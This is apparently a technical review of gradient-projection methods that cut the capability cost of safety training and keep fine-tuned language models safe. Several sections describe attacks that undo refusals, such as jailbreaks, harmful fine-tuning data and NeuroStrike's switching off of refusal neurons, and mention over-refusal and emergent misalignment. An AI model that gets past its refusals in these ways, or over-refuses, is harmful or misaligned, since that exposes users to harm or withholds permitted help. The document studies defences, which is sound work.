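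The optimizer could account for some of the early damage. The theorem assumes very small steps along exact gradients, while developers usually train with Adam on noisy batches. In the first example, the gradient for x is tiny at first, so x moves slowly. Adam's rescaling would remove most of that delay, moving x about as fast as y from the second step onward. The safety loss would then grow roughly as t² instead of t⁴, and a weak coupling would do almost as much harm as a strong one.

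## Experiments that remove the capability-harming part of safety training

Several teams have tried to reduce the alignment tax with training methods that remove the conflicting part of each safety update, or an approximation of it. These experiments are closer to a causal test of whether gradient conflict produces the tax than cosine measurements are, but most of them also change things other than the conflict.

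The methods build on continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones. In 2017 David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced gradient episodic memory (GEM), which stores a few examples of each old task and alters a new update only if it would raise the loss on them. In 2019 Mehrdad Farajtabar and colleagues proposed orthogonal gradient descent, which stores gradient directions from old tasks and removes any part of a new update that lies along them, whether that part would hurt or help. In 2021 Gobinda Saha and colleagues published gradient projection memory (GPM), which stores the directions that each layer's inputs occupied on old tasks and keeps new updates orthogonal to them.

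### How OGPSA works

Sun, Zhang and colleagues treat safety training as one more task in such a sequence. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), uses a small reference set for each ability it is meant to protect. The main experiments use 200 general instructions with good answers to protect helpfulness, and 200 factual questions with correct answers to protect truthfulness.

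OGPSA computes the gradient of the loss on each reference set, g₁ and g₂, and turns the pair into an orthonormal basis, meaning vectors of length one at right angles to each other. The first basis vector u₁ is g₁ divided by its length. The second, u₂, is what remains of g₂ after subtracting its component along u₁, again scaled to length one. If almost nothing remains, the two gradients were nearly parallel and OGPSA drops the second vector. Every safety gradient then loses its components along the basis before the model takes a step:

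g̃ = g_safe − (g_safe · u₁) u₁ − (g_safe · u₂) u₂.

The reference gradients change as the model trains, so OGPSA recomputes the basis every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 steps in DPO. Just after each recomputation, a small plain gradient step along g̃ leaves both reference losses unchanged to first order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues prove that, among all directions with this property, g̃ lowers the safety loss fastest. They present this as a local result about the chosen reference losses, not as a guarantee about benchmark scores.

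Unlike PCGrad, OGPSA removes the overlap between the safety and task gradients even when they agree. Suppose the task gradient in the earlier two-parameter model were (1, 2) instead of (−1, 2), with g_safe still (3, 1). The gradients would then agree, and a plain safety step of 0.1 would lower the safety loss by 1.0 and the task loss by 0.5. OGPSA would change the safety gradient to (2, −1), and a step of the same size would lower the safety loss by only 0.5 and leave the task loss unchanged, which is worse than the plain step on both losses.

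Sun, Liu and colleagues avoid this waste in their method for reasoning models by projecting the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient. They prove that the cumulative first-order tax is then zero or negative, and they bound the higher-order remainder using the squared learning rates and gradient lengths. They also warn that severe conflict can remove so much of the safety gradient that the model learns little safety.

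### What OGPSA preserved

Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples where the desired answer is a refusal. They used SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO, and tested each model on four safety and six general benchmarks. Their main measure, average gain, is the mean of the ten relative changes from the original model's scores. For Qwen after SFT, OGPSA raises the average gain from 33.91 to 39.06 per cent.

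The last column below shows how much each benchmark contributes to that difference. The first four rows measure safety, and higher scores are better throughout.

| Benchmark | Before training | Plain SFT | OGPSA | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmful prompts only) | 65.50 | 87.00 | 87.50 | +0.1 |
| WildChat (toxic prompts) | 16.00 | 64.20 | 57.60 | −4.1 |
| Stereotype (prompts about social groups) | 96.74 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.0 |
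| StrongReject (jailbreak attempts) | 44.83 | 90.48 | 87.37 | −0.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.79 | 3.61 | +8.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.18 | 34.18 | 34.68 | +0.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.50 | 72.00 | 73.21 | +0.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 64.33 | 57.30 | 63.03 | +0.9 |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless answers) | 88.77 | 88.34 | 89.97 | +0.2 |
| AdvGLUE (deliberately altered text) | 77.55 | 69.48 | 69.72 | 0.0 |

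SimpleQA adds 8.5 points to OGPSA's lead over plain SFT in average percentage change, more than the whole lead of 5.15. Without SimpleQA, plain SFT is ahead by 46.2 to 42.5. The original model answers only about 144 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions correctly, so small changes in that count become large percentages. The number of correct answers fell to 34 with plain SFT and rose to 156 with OGPSA. WildChat distorts the average too, since its rise from 16.00 to 64.20 accounts for 30 of plain SFT's 33.91 points. Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise readers to treat the individual scores as the main evidence.

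The SimpleQA loss might also come from over-refusal, because the model has just trained on 10,000 refusals and the benchmark gives no credit for declining to answer. None of the ten benchmarks measures refusals of harmless requests directly, because the researchers used only the harmful half of XSTest.

The IFEval result is clearer. Plain SFT lowered the model's score by 7.0 points, and OGPSA recovered 5.7 of them. On AdvGLUE, OGPSA recovered 0.2 of the 8.1 points lost. The HHH gain is doubtful because the ablation tables list a score of 87.07 for what appears to be the same OGPSA setting, which is lower than plain SFT's score.

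Simple averages of the scores avoid the problem of tiny bases. The following table gives them for all six training runs.

| Model and training | Safety, plain | Safety, OGPSA | Capability before training | Capability, plain | Capability, OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT | 85.4 | 83.1 | 56.9 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen, DPO | 72.6 | 78.9 | 56.9 | 55.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 88.4 | 87.8 | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
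| Llama, SFT | 79.8 | 80.1 | 49.3 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| Llama, DPO | 72.9 | 73.8 | 49.3 | 40.4 | 49.2 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 79.7 | 80.0 | 49.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

OGPSA performed better than the recalculated headline figure suggests. It kept more capability in all six runs, and safety fell by more than a point in only one, Qwen SFT. The largest recovery was in Llama after DPO, where IFEval rose from 41.22 to 63.77 and AdvGLUE from 33.17 to 49.59. Sun, Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, so differences of one or two points are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain an 8.8-point recovery in the average.

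### Which reference directions matter

The reference data made a large difference. In Qwen SFT, protecting only the direction derived from general instructions left SimpleQA at 1.16 and IFEval at 58.04, barely above plain SFT. Protecting only the direction derived from factual questions brought them to 3.70 and 62.85, about as high as protecting both directions. The number of examples mattered much less. With 50 examples per set instead of 200, SimpleQA was 3.35 and IFEval was 61.74.

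When Sun, Zhang and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 school mathematics problems, the SimpleQA score still recovered to 3.44, even though SimpleQA does not test mathematics. IFEval reached 60.63, and average safety was 85.9, slightly higher than with plain SFT. This experiment fits poorly with their conclusion that the reference data should match the abilities a developer wants to keep. Mathematics problems and factual questions both call for a definite answer, so the direction that OGPSA protects may have more to do with answering a question at all than with any particular knowledge. That would also be consistent with over-refusal as the cause of the SimpleQA loss.

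When the basis was computed once at the start and never refreshed, nearly all of the benefit on SimpleQA and IFEval disappeared, with scores after SFT of 1.02 and 58.04 respectively. This agrees with the theoretical argument that curvature can make a fixed projection outdated. The standard schedule refreshes the basis about 8 times in the 234 steps of SFT and about 16 times in the 78 steps of DPO.

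In the DPO experiments, Qwen's StrongReject score rose from 63.60 without projection to 72.64 with a refresh every five steps and 80.59 with a refresh every two. To first order, removing part of the safety gradient can only slow the fall of the safety loss, so a better-maintained projection should not have made the model safer. Luck is an unsatisfying explanation because the trend is steady, so OGPSA has some effect in DPO that the first-order account leaves out.

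On eight A800 processors, plain SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes and OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes. Training with 10,000 general examples mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes.

### NSPO: protecting a layer's outputs

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect what each layer computes instead of a loss. Their method, NSPO, is closer to GPM. A layer with weight matrix W turns an input vector k into the output Wk. Niu and colleagues run 1,000 common-sense, mathematics and coding examples through the original model and collect the inputs to a layer as the columns of a matrix K. If safety training changes the weights by Δ and ΔK = 0, then

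(W + Δ)K = WK,

so the layer's outputs on those examples stay the same. Changes with this property lie in what they call the null space of K.

To find it, NSPO computes the eigenvectors of KKᵀ, a much smaller matrix than K because the examples contain far more word fragments than the layer has input dimensions. It discards the eigenvectors that general inputs use heavily and projects every safety gradient onto the rest. The safety gradients come from a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a moderator model scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. NSPO drops GRPO's usual KL penalty for drifting from the original model.

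If every layer satisfied this guarantee exactly, it would be stronger than OGPSA's, because the network would give the same outputs on the stored examples no matter how far its weights moved. Real eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so NSPO allows updates along directions with eigenvalues up to 0.0005. The squared change in a layer's outputs on the stored examples can then be as large as 0.0005 times the squared size of the weight change. The guarantee extends to other prompts only to the extent that their inputs use the same directions as the stored examples, and an optimizer such as Adam can push the update out of the null space.

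Niu and colleagues also prove that the projected gradient still improves the safety objective if the step is small enough. Projection onto any subspace has this property unless it removes the gradient entirely, so the proof does not show that the remaining directions are enough to learn safety well. That depends on harmful prompts using some directions that general prompts barely use.

The averages below cover seven safety benchmarks and seven general ones. BFPO, a competing method, trains on a mixture of safety and general data.

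| Model | Harmful-response rate | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 10.7 | 58.9 |
| + BFPO | 8.0 | 59.1 |
| + NSPO | 3.2 | 59.1 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, before training | 7.7 | 43.6 |
| + BFPO | 6.7 | 44.2 |
| + NSPO | 3.1 | 43.0 |

NSPO made both models much safer with almost no loss of capability. The largest drop was on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, where Llama's score fell from 96.15 to 93.23.

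Without the KL penalty, GRPO made the model safe but significantly reduced its general capability. Adding the penalty preserved capability but improved safety much less. NSPO made the model safe while preserving its capability, and its training steps took only about 5 per cent longer for Llama and 8 per cent longer for Qwen than those of GRPO without the penalty.

Niu and colleagues tested the penalty at only one strength, though, and a weaker penalty might have balanced safety and capability better. NSPO's settings also trade one against the other. When they built K from 2,000 examples instead of 500, capability improved and safety declined, because more examples leave a smaller null space. The eigenvalue threshold also affects this tradeoff by changing the size of the null space.

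NSPO never computes a capability gradient, so it blocks changes that would help capabilities along with those that would harm them. Its success is good evidence that safety training does damage by disturbing computations that general tasks rely on, but this disturbance need not involve gradient conflict.

### RACO: helpfulness against harmlessness

Some conflicts come from the preferences themselves. If annotators label answer A as more helpful and answer B as more harmless, the DPO gradients for that pair point in opposite directions, so no update can improve the fit to both labels. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) finds that a reward model trained on both kinds of preference often performs worse than models trained on only one.

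Chen, Li and colleagues designed RACO (reward-free alignment for conflicted objectives) for this situation. The developer chooses a weight for each objective, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and RACO computes the weighted gradient g₀. It then uses CAGrad to find a correction, a mixture of the objectives' gradients that favours whichever objective is improving least. Left alone, CAGrad may give an objective with a weight of 0.2 most of the correction, against the developer's wishes. RACO therefore caps each objective's share of the mixture at its chosen weight. The final update is

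g₀ + c‖g₀‖u,

where u is a vector of length one along the capped mixture and c sets the strength of the correction.

They prove that any point at which RACO settles is a stationary point of the weighted loss. That is also where ordinary training on the weighted sum settles, so the theorem gives no reason to expect results beyond the reach of scalarization. Their worked example illustrates this. Two objectives disagree completely about two prompts, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95. After 100 steps the two losses are 2.87 and 0.06 with the weighted sum, 1.77 and 0.19 with CAGrad, and 2.19 and 0.12 with RACO. In this example the Pareto frontier is the curve

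e^(−L₁) + e^(−L₂) = 1,

and all three results lie within 0.003 of it. The methods have reached different compromises on the same frontier. A plain weighted sum with a weight of about 0.11 on the first objective would settle almost exactly where RACO was after 100 steps.

The results on language models are more favourable. Chen, Li and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen and Gemma models on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, and compared RACO with the weighted sum at five weights. RACO achieved a better frontier, as scored by two judge models. In direct comparisons that prioritized harmlessness, it beat its two competitors most clearly when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, winning 53 to 77 per cent of comparisons. At equal weights it won 47 to 71 per cent, and three of the eight win rates were below 50 per cent.

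Varying the weights makes this a fairer test than most, but RACO also takes longer steps. The update is almost 1 + c times the length of g₀ when the correction points in nearly the same direction, and the researchers chose c between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the model. With plain gradient steps, that amounts to raising the learning rate by 40 to 80 per cent. Adam would cancel a constant increase, but not one that varies from step to step. Running the weighted sum at several learning rates would show whether the longer steps explain RACO's results.

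RACO's experiments also provide little evidence about the alignment tax, because they measure how helpful a model's answers to risky prompts are. A model could improve on that measure while getting worse at mathematics.

### Ruling out other explanations

A projection method changes the direction of the update, its length, and often the data that influence training. The main experiments on the three methods only partly control for these changes.

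| Control | OGPSA | NSPO | RACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection against a random subspace | Missing | Missing | Does not apply |
| Equal step length | Missing | Missing, but weight movement plotted | Missing |
| Tuned data mixture or weights | One mixture | One penalty strength | Five weights |
| Removing only harmful overlap | Missing | Missing | Does not apply |

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows why a random subspace is a useful control. The paper is about emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. Preventing the weights from changing in suspect directions lowered a measure of misalignment by 0.541, and the same restriction on random directions lowered it by 0.149. More than a quarter of the apparent effect therefore came from restricting the weights in general, rather than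 from the choice of directions.

This random-direction control would be informative for NSPO, which blocks many directions in each layer, but almost useless for OGPSA. Two random directions among some seven billion contain practically none of the safety gradient, so removing them is effectively the same as plain training. A better control would remove as large a share of the gradient as OGPSA does, but along directions unrelated to capability. The unsuccessful versions of OGPSA, which used a stale basis or a general-instruction direction, come close to this. They applied the same operation as the successful versions but recovered little on SimpleQA or IFEval, which suggests that the choice of direction matters. It is hard to be sure without knowing how much of the gradient each version removed.

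That missing number would also show whether shorter steps could explain OGPSA's results. If the safety gradient had a cosine of 0.1 with each of the two basis vectors, OGPSA would shorten it by only 1 per cent, far too little to explain the results. At a cosine of 0.5 with each, it would shorten it by 29 per cent. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also tested a model that moved less, made by averaging the weights of the original and safety-trained models. For Llama after SFT, averaging preserved the same capability as OGPSA, 48.7, but safety was only 69.9 instead of 80.1, so moving less in the same direction evidently gives a worse trade-off. Under NSPO, the weights appeared to move further than under either version of GRPO, which gives no support to the idea that NSPO works by making smaller changes. However, this evidence comes from a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that does not preserve distances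 reliably.

Learning rate still needs its own comparison, because it can matter as much as projection. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools with two combinations of learning rate and batch size. The lower setting scored 1.03 points less on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. That is slightly more than OGPSA's best recovery, achieved without projection, although the task was not safety training. A lower rate does not always help. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), cutting the rate to a fifth made a 14-billion-parameter model lose more general ability after one pass over reasoning data. Its IFEval score fell from 64.2 to 40.5, compared with 54.3 at the higher rate. A low rate can also leave some loss that another method can reduce. In *Spurious Forgetting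 in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), freezing part of a Llama model recovered most of the general ability it was still losing at a low rate. Projection could likewise improve a well-tuned run, but only a direct comparison would show whether it does.

The data-mixing baseline for OGPSA is the weakest part of the evidence. It combined 10,000 safety examples with 10,000 general ones, but the general examples were much longer and made up about 84 per cent of the text. Average safety for Qwen after SFT fell to 68.4. Capability was 52.0, lower than with safety data alone, so the general examples were harming the model. A developer would try smaller shares of general data and better examples. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that models can rehearse on their own generated text, and that penalizing changes in their predictions on rehearsed text reduces forgetting most.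 *Replay on Demand* (2026) compares several fixed shares of old data and plots new learning against forgetting for each, a comparison that should also be run for OGPSA.

*Joint Flashback Adaptation for Forgetting-Resistant Instruction Tuning* (2025) has a cleaner design, comparing the same method with and without PCGrad, but it concerns general instructions rather than safety. PCGrad improved results on the new tasks and on two of the old benchmarks, but results on a third, a set of school science questions, were better without it. The paper attributes this exception to skills that carried over from the new tasks.

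None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the overlap's sign, but OGPSA makes that easy to test. Researchers could compare plain training with two versions of OGPSA at the same step length, one that removes only the overlap that would raise a reference loss and one that removes only the overlap that would lower it. If conflict causes the alignment tax, the first version should preserve capability and the second should make the tax worse. Sun, Zhang and colleagues list diagnostics of gradient conflict and baselines that use equal computation as future work.

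## Experiments that remove the safety-harming part of later fine-tuning

Projection can also protect safety from a later task. Companies that fine-tune models on customers' data may not know that some examples are harmful, so several recent defences correct the gradient from that data during training instead of trying to clean the data first.

### How SafeGrad works

At every step, SafeGrad computes one gradient, g_task, on a batch of customer examples and another, g_safe, on a batch of trusted safety examples. If their inner product is negative, it removes the part of g_task that lies along g_safe, using the same formula as PCGrad. Otherwise it leaves g_task unchanged. It then adds ρ g_safe, where ρ is a fixed weight (normally 1), and updates the model in the direction opposite to the sum. Unlike PCGrad, it never alters the safety gradient.

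In the earlier two-parameter model, g_task changes from (−1, 2) to (−0.7, 2.1), and the total gradient is (2.3, 3.1). The safety loss falls at a rate of 10, compared with 9 under a plain sum, and the task loss falls at 3.9 instead of 4.

That total is also equal to g_task plus 1.1 times g_safe. Whenever the gradients conflict, SafeGrad's update is

g_task + (ρ + |cos| × ‖g_task‖ / ‖g_safe‖) g_safe,

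where cos is their cosine similarity. This is a weighted sum in which the weight on safety rises with the conflict. At a cosine of −0.05, which Yi and colleagues measured with 25 per cent harmful data, gradients of equal length would raise the weight only from 1 to 1.05. To double it, the task gradient would have to be twenty times as long as the safety gradient.

Such a difference in length is plausible early in training because SafeGrad uses KL divergence as its safety loss, and the gradient of that loss is small while the model's answers to the safety prompts are close to the original ones. With a fixed weight on the safety loss, the model would drift until the safety gradient grew large enough to counter the task gradient, whereas projection removes the opposing part of the task gradient however short the safety gradient is. SafeGrad's loss therefore keeps the model close to its original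 answers on these prompts and does not train it to be safer than it was.

### Results with contaminated data

For the main experiment, Yi and colleagues used their standard setup, fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B-IT on the sentiment task. They trained for ten passes over 1,000 customer examples, of which 5 to 25 per cent were harmful. The defences that needed safety data had 100 safety examples. An automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, rated the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

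The table compares SafeGrad with three simpler defences. One mixes the safety examples into the customer's data. Lisa alternates between training on safety data and on customer data, with a penalty for moving far from the previous phase. PTST leaves out the usual safety instructions during fine-tuning and restores them when people use the model. All values are percentages, and the first five columns give the harmful-response rate at each level of contamination.

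| Defence | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Task accuracy at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 94.0 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 94.3 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 | 94.3 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 93.5 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 93.9 |

SafeGrad kept the model safe at every level of contamination, and at 25 per cent the model got only one fewer of the 872 test sentences right than the undefended model. Mixing in safety examples worked equally well at 5 per cent but failed as the harmful share grew. SafeGrad also worked on other models. Averaged over the five levels, the harmful-response rate on Llama-3-8B was 2.9 per cent with SafeGrad and 53.1 per cent without a defence, and on Qwen2.5-7B it was 5.8 per cent with SafeGrad and 45.5 per cent without.

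Part of SafeGrad's success is hard to attribute to removing conflict. At 5 and 10 per cent contamination, the average conflict is near zero, yet SafeGrad cut the harmful-response rate by 32 and 47 points. There could still be conflict in individual batches, since a batch of ten examples may contain several harmful ones or none. But PTST also prevented most of the damage without changing the gradients.

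### How much projection contributes

SafeGrad differs from mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data because it projects gradients and uses a different safety loss. Yi and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the projection but uses an ordinary loss on refusal text. With 20 per cent harmful data, the results were as follows.

| Method | Safety loss | Projection | Harmful-response rate | Task accuracy |
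|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | No | 54.1 | 94.4 |
| Safety examples mixed in | Refusal text | No | 32.7 | 93.8 |
| SafeGrad, simpler version | Refusal text | Yes | 11.7 | 93.7 |
| SafeGrad | KL divergence | Yes | 4.4 | 93.5 |

The simpler version of SafeGrad, which uses projection without the KL loss, accounts for 21 of the 28 points between mixing and the full method, and adding the KL loss accounts for the other 7. Projection may not explain all 21 points, because the simpler version also gives safety much more weight than mixing does. Mixing combines 100 safety examples with 1,000 customer examples, while SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at every step and gives it the same weight as the customer batch. If every example counts equally within a batch, SafeGrad gives safety ten times as much weight relative to the task as mixing does, even when the projection does nothing.

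The choice of safety loss matters far more when safety data are scarce. With 10 per cent harmful data and only ten safety examples, SafeGrad had a harmful-response rate of 31.5 per cent using refusal text and 4.6 per cent using KL divergence. A model can probably memorize ten refusals quickly. The loss on them would then be nearly flat, so projection based on its gradient would do little to prevent other damage. The KL loss compares the probabilities of all possible next words, so each example constrains the model much more.

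Yi and colleagues did not test the KL penalty without projection at several weights. They varied the weight, ρ, from 0.5 to 100, but always with projection on. The harmful-response rate fell from 4.4 to as low as 3.4 per cent, while accuracy fell from 93.9 to 92.8. If a tuned KL penalty alone did as well, projection would be unnecessary. They also plot the cosine after projection, which stays at zero, but the formula guarantees this, so the plot doesn't help explain why the model stayed safe.

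A provider that expects contaminated data therefore has good reason to use SafeGrad, though its success does not yet show that gradient conflict caused the damage. However, the full method used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning, and the simpler version used about twice as much.

### A less favourable comparison

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) retested SafeGrad in *Surgery*, which introduces a competing defence. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, mostly school mathematics, and used a different automatic judge. The test isn't fully independent, because Tiansheng Huang is an author of both the SafeGrad paper and *Surgery*.

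The comparison includes AsFT, which restricts training to a direction considered safe. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes AsFT as taking the difference in weights between the aligned model and its unaligned base, and suppressing updates orthogonal to that direction. SafeGrad, by contrast, removes only one direction from the update, and only when there is a conflict.

Surgery targets attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. It penalizes heads that concentrate more on one particular word, usually the first, in harmful answers than in refusals. It trains on examples of both, so it uses harmful data that SafeGrad doesn't need.

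| Defence | Harmful-response rate, harmless data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 27.6 | 28.0 | 65.6 |
| SafeGrad | 13.1 | 18.5 | 18.2 | 64.6 |
| AsFT | 15.0 | 16.1 | 17.2 | 61.1 |
| Lisa | 11.3 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 69.1 |
| Surgery | 5.5 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 68.7 |

SafeGrad still helped when the data was contaminated, but Lisa did better on both safety and accuracy. The ranking depended on the model. On Gemma-2-9B with 10 per cent harmful data, SafeGrad's harmful-response rate was 9.5 per cent, compared with 32.2 per cent for Lisa. On Qwen2.5-14B, both rates were about 17 per cent.

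These results differ greatly from the original paper's, even for the same model and task. For Llama-3-8B on sentiment classification, Yi and colleagues report average harmful-response rates of 2.9 per cent for SafeGrad and 50.2 per cent for Lisa. Liu and colleagues report 16.1 and 18.7 per cent respectively, at 10 per cent contamination. Different judges could shift all the rates together, but could not shrink the gap between the two methods from 47 points to less than 3. LoRA, the learning rate and the settings of each defence are more likely explanations, and any of them could matter more than whether a defence uses projection.

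AsFT and SafeGrad protected safety about equally well, but AsFT's accuracy ranged from 50.5 per cent on harmless data to 68.2 per cent with 10 per cent harmful data. The harmful examples probably didn't make the model better at mathematics, so small differences in this comparison deserve little weight. One would expect a strong penalty to lower accuracy, since almost all of a task's gradient is orthogonal to any single direction in a model with billions of parameters.

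### NeuronGuard's random choice

Gao and colleagues were concerned that always correcting the same gradient would favour one objective. When the gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random, removes the component that opposes the other, and adds the two. In the two-parameter model, correcting the task gradient gives (2.3, 3.1), as in SafeGrad, and correcting the safety gradient gives (1.8, 3.4). The average of these is (2.05, 3.25). For any two conflicting gradients, this average is halfway between the plain sum, here (2, 3), and PCGrad's update, here (2.1, 3.5).

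The threat is also different, because the customer data contain nothing harmful and the attacks come after fine-tuning. Five of the six attacks are jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The sixth, NeuroStrike, switches off the neurons most responsible for refusing. NeuronGuard prepares the model for this attack by training it without those neurons.

Gao and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks, using 2,000 customer examples and averaging over ten random seeds. With Llama-3.1-8B on sentiment classification, the five jailbreaks succeeded between 15 and 35 per cent of the time without a defence, and at most 1 per cent with NeuronGuard. NeuroStrike's success rate fell from 89 to 4 per cent. Across all models and tasks, NeuronGuard lowered task accuracy by 1 to 7 points.

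They then removed parts of the method, again with Llama on sentiment classification. All values are percentages.

| Version | Task accuracy | Jailbreak success | NeuroStrike success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronGuard | 92 | 0–1 | 4 |
| Both gradients projected | 66 | 6–17 | 22 |
| No projection | 59 | 10–15 | 80 |
| Refusal training without switching off neurons | 92 | 7–11 | 71 |

The SafeGrad experiments lacked this direct comparison. Without projection, accuracy fell to 59 per cent on a task where guessing would get about half the answers right, which seems to show a large benefit from projection. But projecting both gradients lowered accuracy nearly as much. NeuronGuard's average update lies halfway between the updates of these two versions, so simple geometry can't explain why it did so much better than either.

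The result is more puzzling because halving or doubling the weight on safety, with projection in place, kept accuracy between 89 and 93 per cent. Projection also changes the relative weights of the two gradients, so it should have a large effect only if the conflict is severe or the gradients differ greatly in length. The random choice adds variation from step to step, and the optimizer may respond to that in ways the average doesn't capture. Testing each version at several learning rates would show whether the two failures come from the direction of the update or from settings that suited only the full method.

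NeuronGuard also worked better when it re-identified the safety neurons more often. The NeuroStrike attack succeeded 4 per cent of the time when NeuronGuard updated its list every 200 steps, and 26 per cent when it updated every 800 steps. OGPSA similarly lost most of its benefit when its protected directions were out of date.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

When gradients don't conflict, a method that corrects only conflicts has little to correct, as Yi and colleagues found on purely harmless data. A noisy batch may still show a slight conflict, but projecting it away barely changes the update. In that case, SafeGrad with a loss on refusal text would be almost the same as training on a weighted sum of the task and safety losses. With the KL loss, projection can still limit changes to the model's answers on safety prompts, whether or not those changes make it less safe.

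After training on harmless data, Liu and colleagues measured a harmful-response rate of 13.1 per cent with SafeGrad and 15.1 per cent without it. The small difference may mean only that there was little damage to prevent, rather than confirming this weakness. When they trained the undefended model on 10 per cent harmful data at a tenth of the usual learning rate, which should have changed it much less, the rate was 14.8 per cent. The original model's rate was therefore probably not much below 15 per cent, and a method designed to preserve that model's behaviour could hardly reach Surgery's 5.5 per cent.

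Researchers also disagree about whether harmless data produce conflict. Gao and colleagues found negative inner products in many steps. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the subspaces of safety and task gradients are often negatively correlated. Their method, SPF, removes the parts of the task gradient that conflict with a small safety subspace. They say a single example is enough to estimate the main direction of this subspace, and they report that SPF recovers nearly all of the original safety while maintaining task performance.

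Other defences restrict updates whether or not the gradients conflict. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, rewrite each weight matrix in new coordinates, based on the inputs the layer receives from safety examples. Their method, WSR-Tune, then freezes the 10 per cent of coordinates to which the safety loss is most sensitive. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on harmless mathematics, harmful requests succeeded 20.8 per cent of the time, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. WSR-Tune reduced this rate to 6.9 per cent, but also lowered mathematics accuracy from 41.2 to 39.0 per cent. Freezing the same share of the original weights reduced the success rate to 9.2 per cent, with an accuracy of 40.4 per cent, so most of the protection did not depend on the new coordinates.

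WSR-Tune never computes the inner product of the task and safety gradients, so its success shows that a defence can work on harmless data without detecting conflict. The main comparison by Kim and colleagues covers eight other defences but not SafeGrad, so it doesn't show whether projection would have done as well. Freezing 1 per cent of the coordinates worked as well as freezing 10 per cent. Either very few directions matter, or training in the new coordinates is itself protective, which is possible because AdamW takes different steps when the coordinates change. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would distinguish these two explanations.

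Preventing some of the safety damage from fine-tuning on harmless data may not require a special defence. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that the damage often comes from poor training settings rather than an inherent trade-off. They reduced unsafe responses from an initial 16 per cent by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps more carefully. A fair test of projection for ordinary fine-tuning would use similarly well-tuned settings and harmless data known to erode safety, then compare the same safety loss with and without projection.

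## Does gradient conflict forecast lost capability?

*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* provides the most direct test of whether gradient conflict can forecast how much capability a model loses in safety training. Its method, CAST (conflict-aware sparse tuning), gives every attention head a conflict score before safety training. The researchers then trained high-scoring and low-scoring heads separately and compared the loss of capability.

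### How CAST scores a head

For each head, CAST computes a safety gradient from 500 harmful prompts with refusals, and a capability gradient from 500 MMLU exam questions with correct answers. It converts their cosine similarity into

O = (1 − cos) / 2,

which runs from 0 for aligned gradients to 1 for opposed ones. CAST then switches the head off and records how far the model's exam accuracy and refusal rate change. It ranks each change against those of the other heads, on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines the two ranks into a sensitivity term:

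S = exp(exam rank − refusal rank).

The conflict score is O × S. A head scores highest when its gradients conflict and the exam answers depend on it more than the refusals do.

O is 0.5, not 0, when gradients are orthogonal, so a head can score highly without any conflict. For example, a head with orthogonal gradients and a sensitivity of 2.4 scores 1.2, while a head with conflicting gradients (a cosine of −0.26) and a sensitivity of 1.1 scores only 0.7.

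The published averages for S don't quite fit the formula. They run from 1.13 in the least sensitive quarter of heads to 2.38 in the most sensitive quarter, but the formula would put about half of all heads below 1. The averages fit e raised to a single rank between 0 and 1, so the experiments may have used a slightly different version of the formula.

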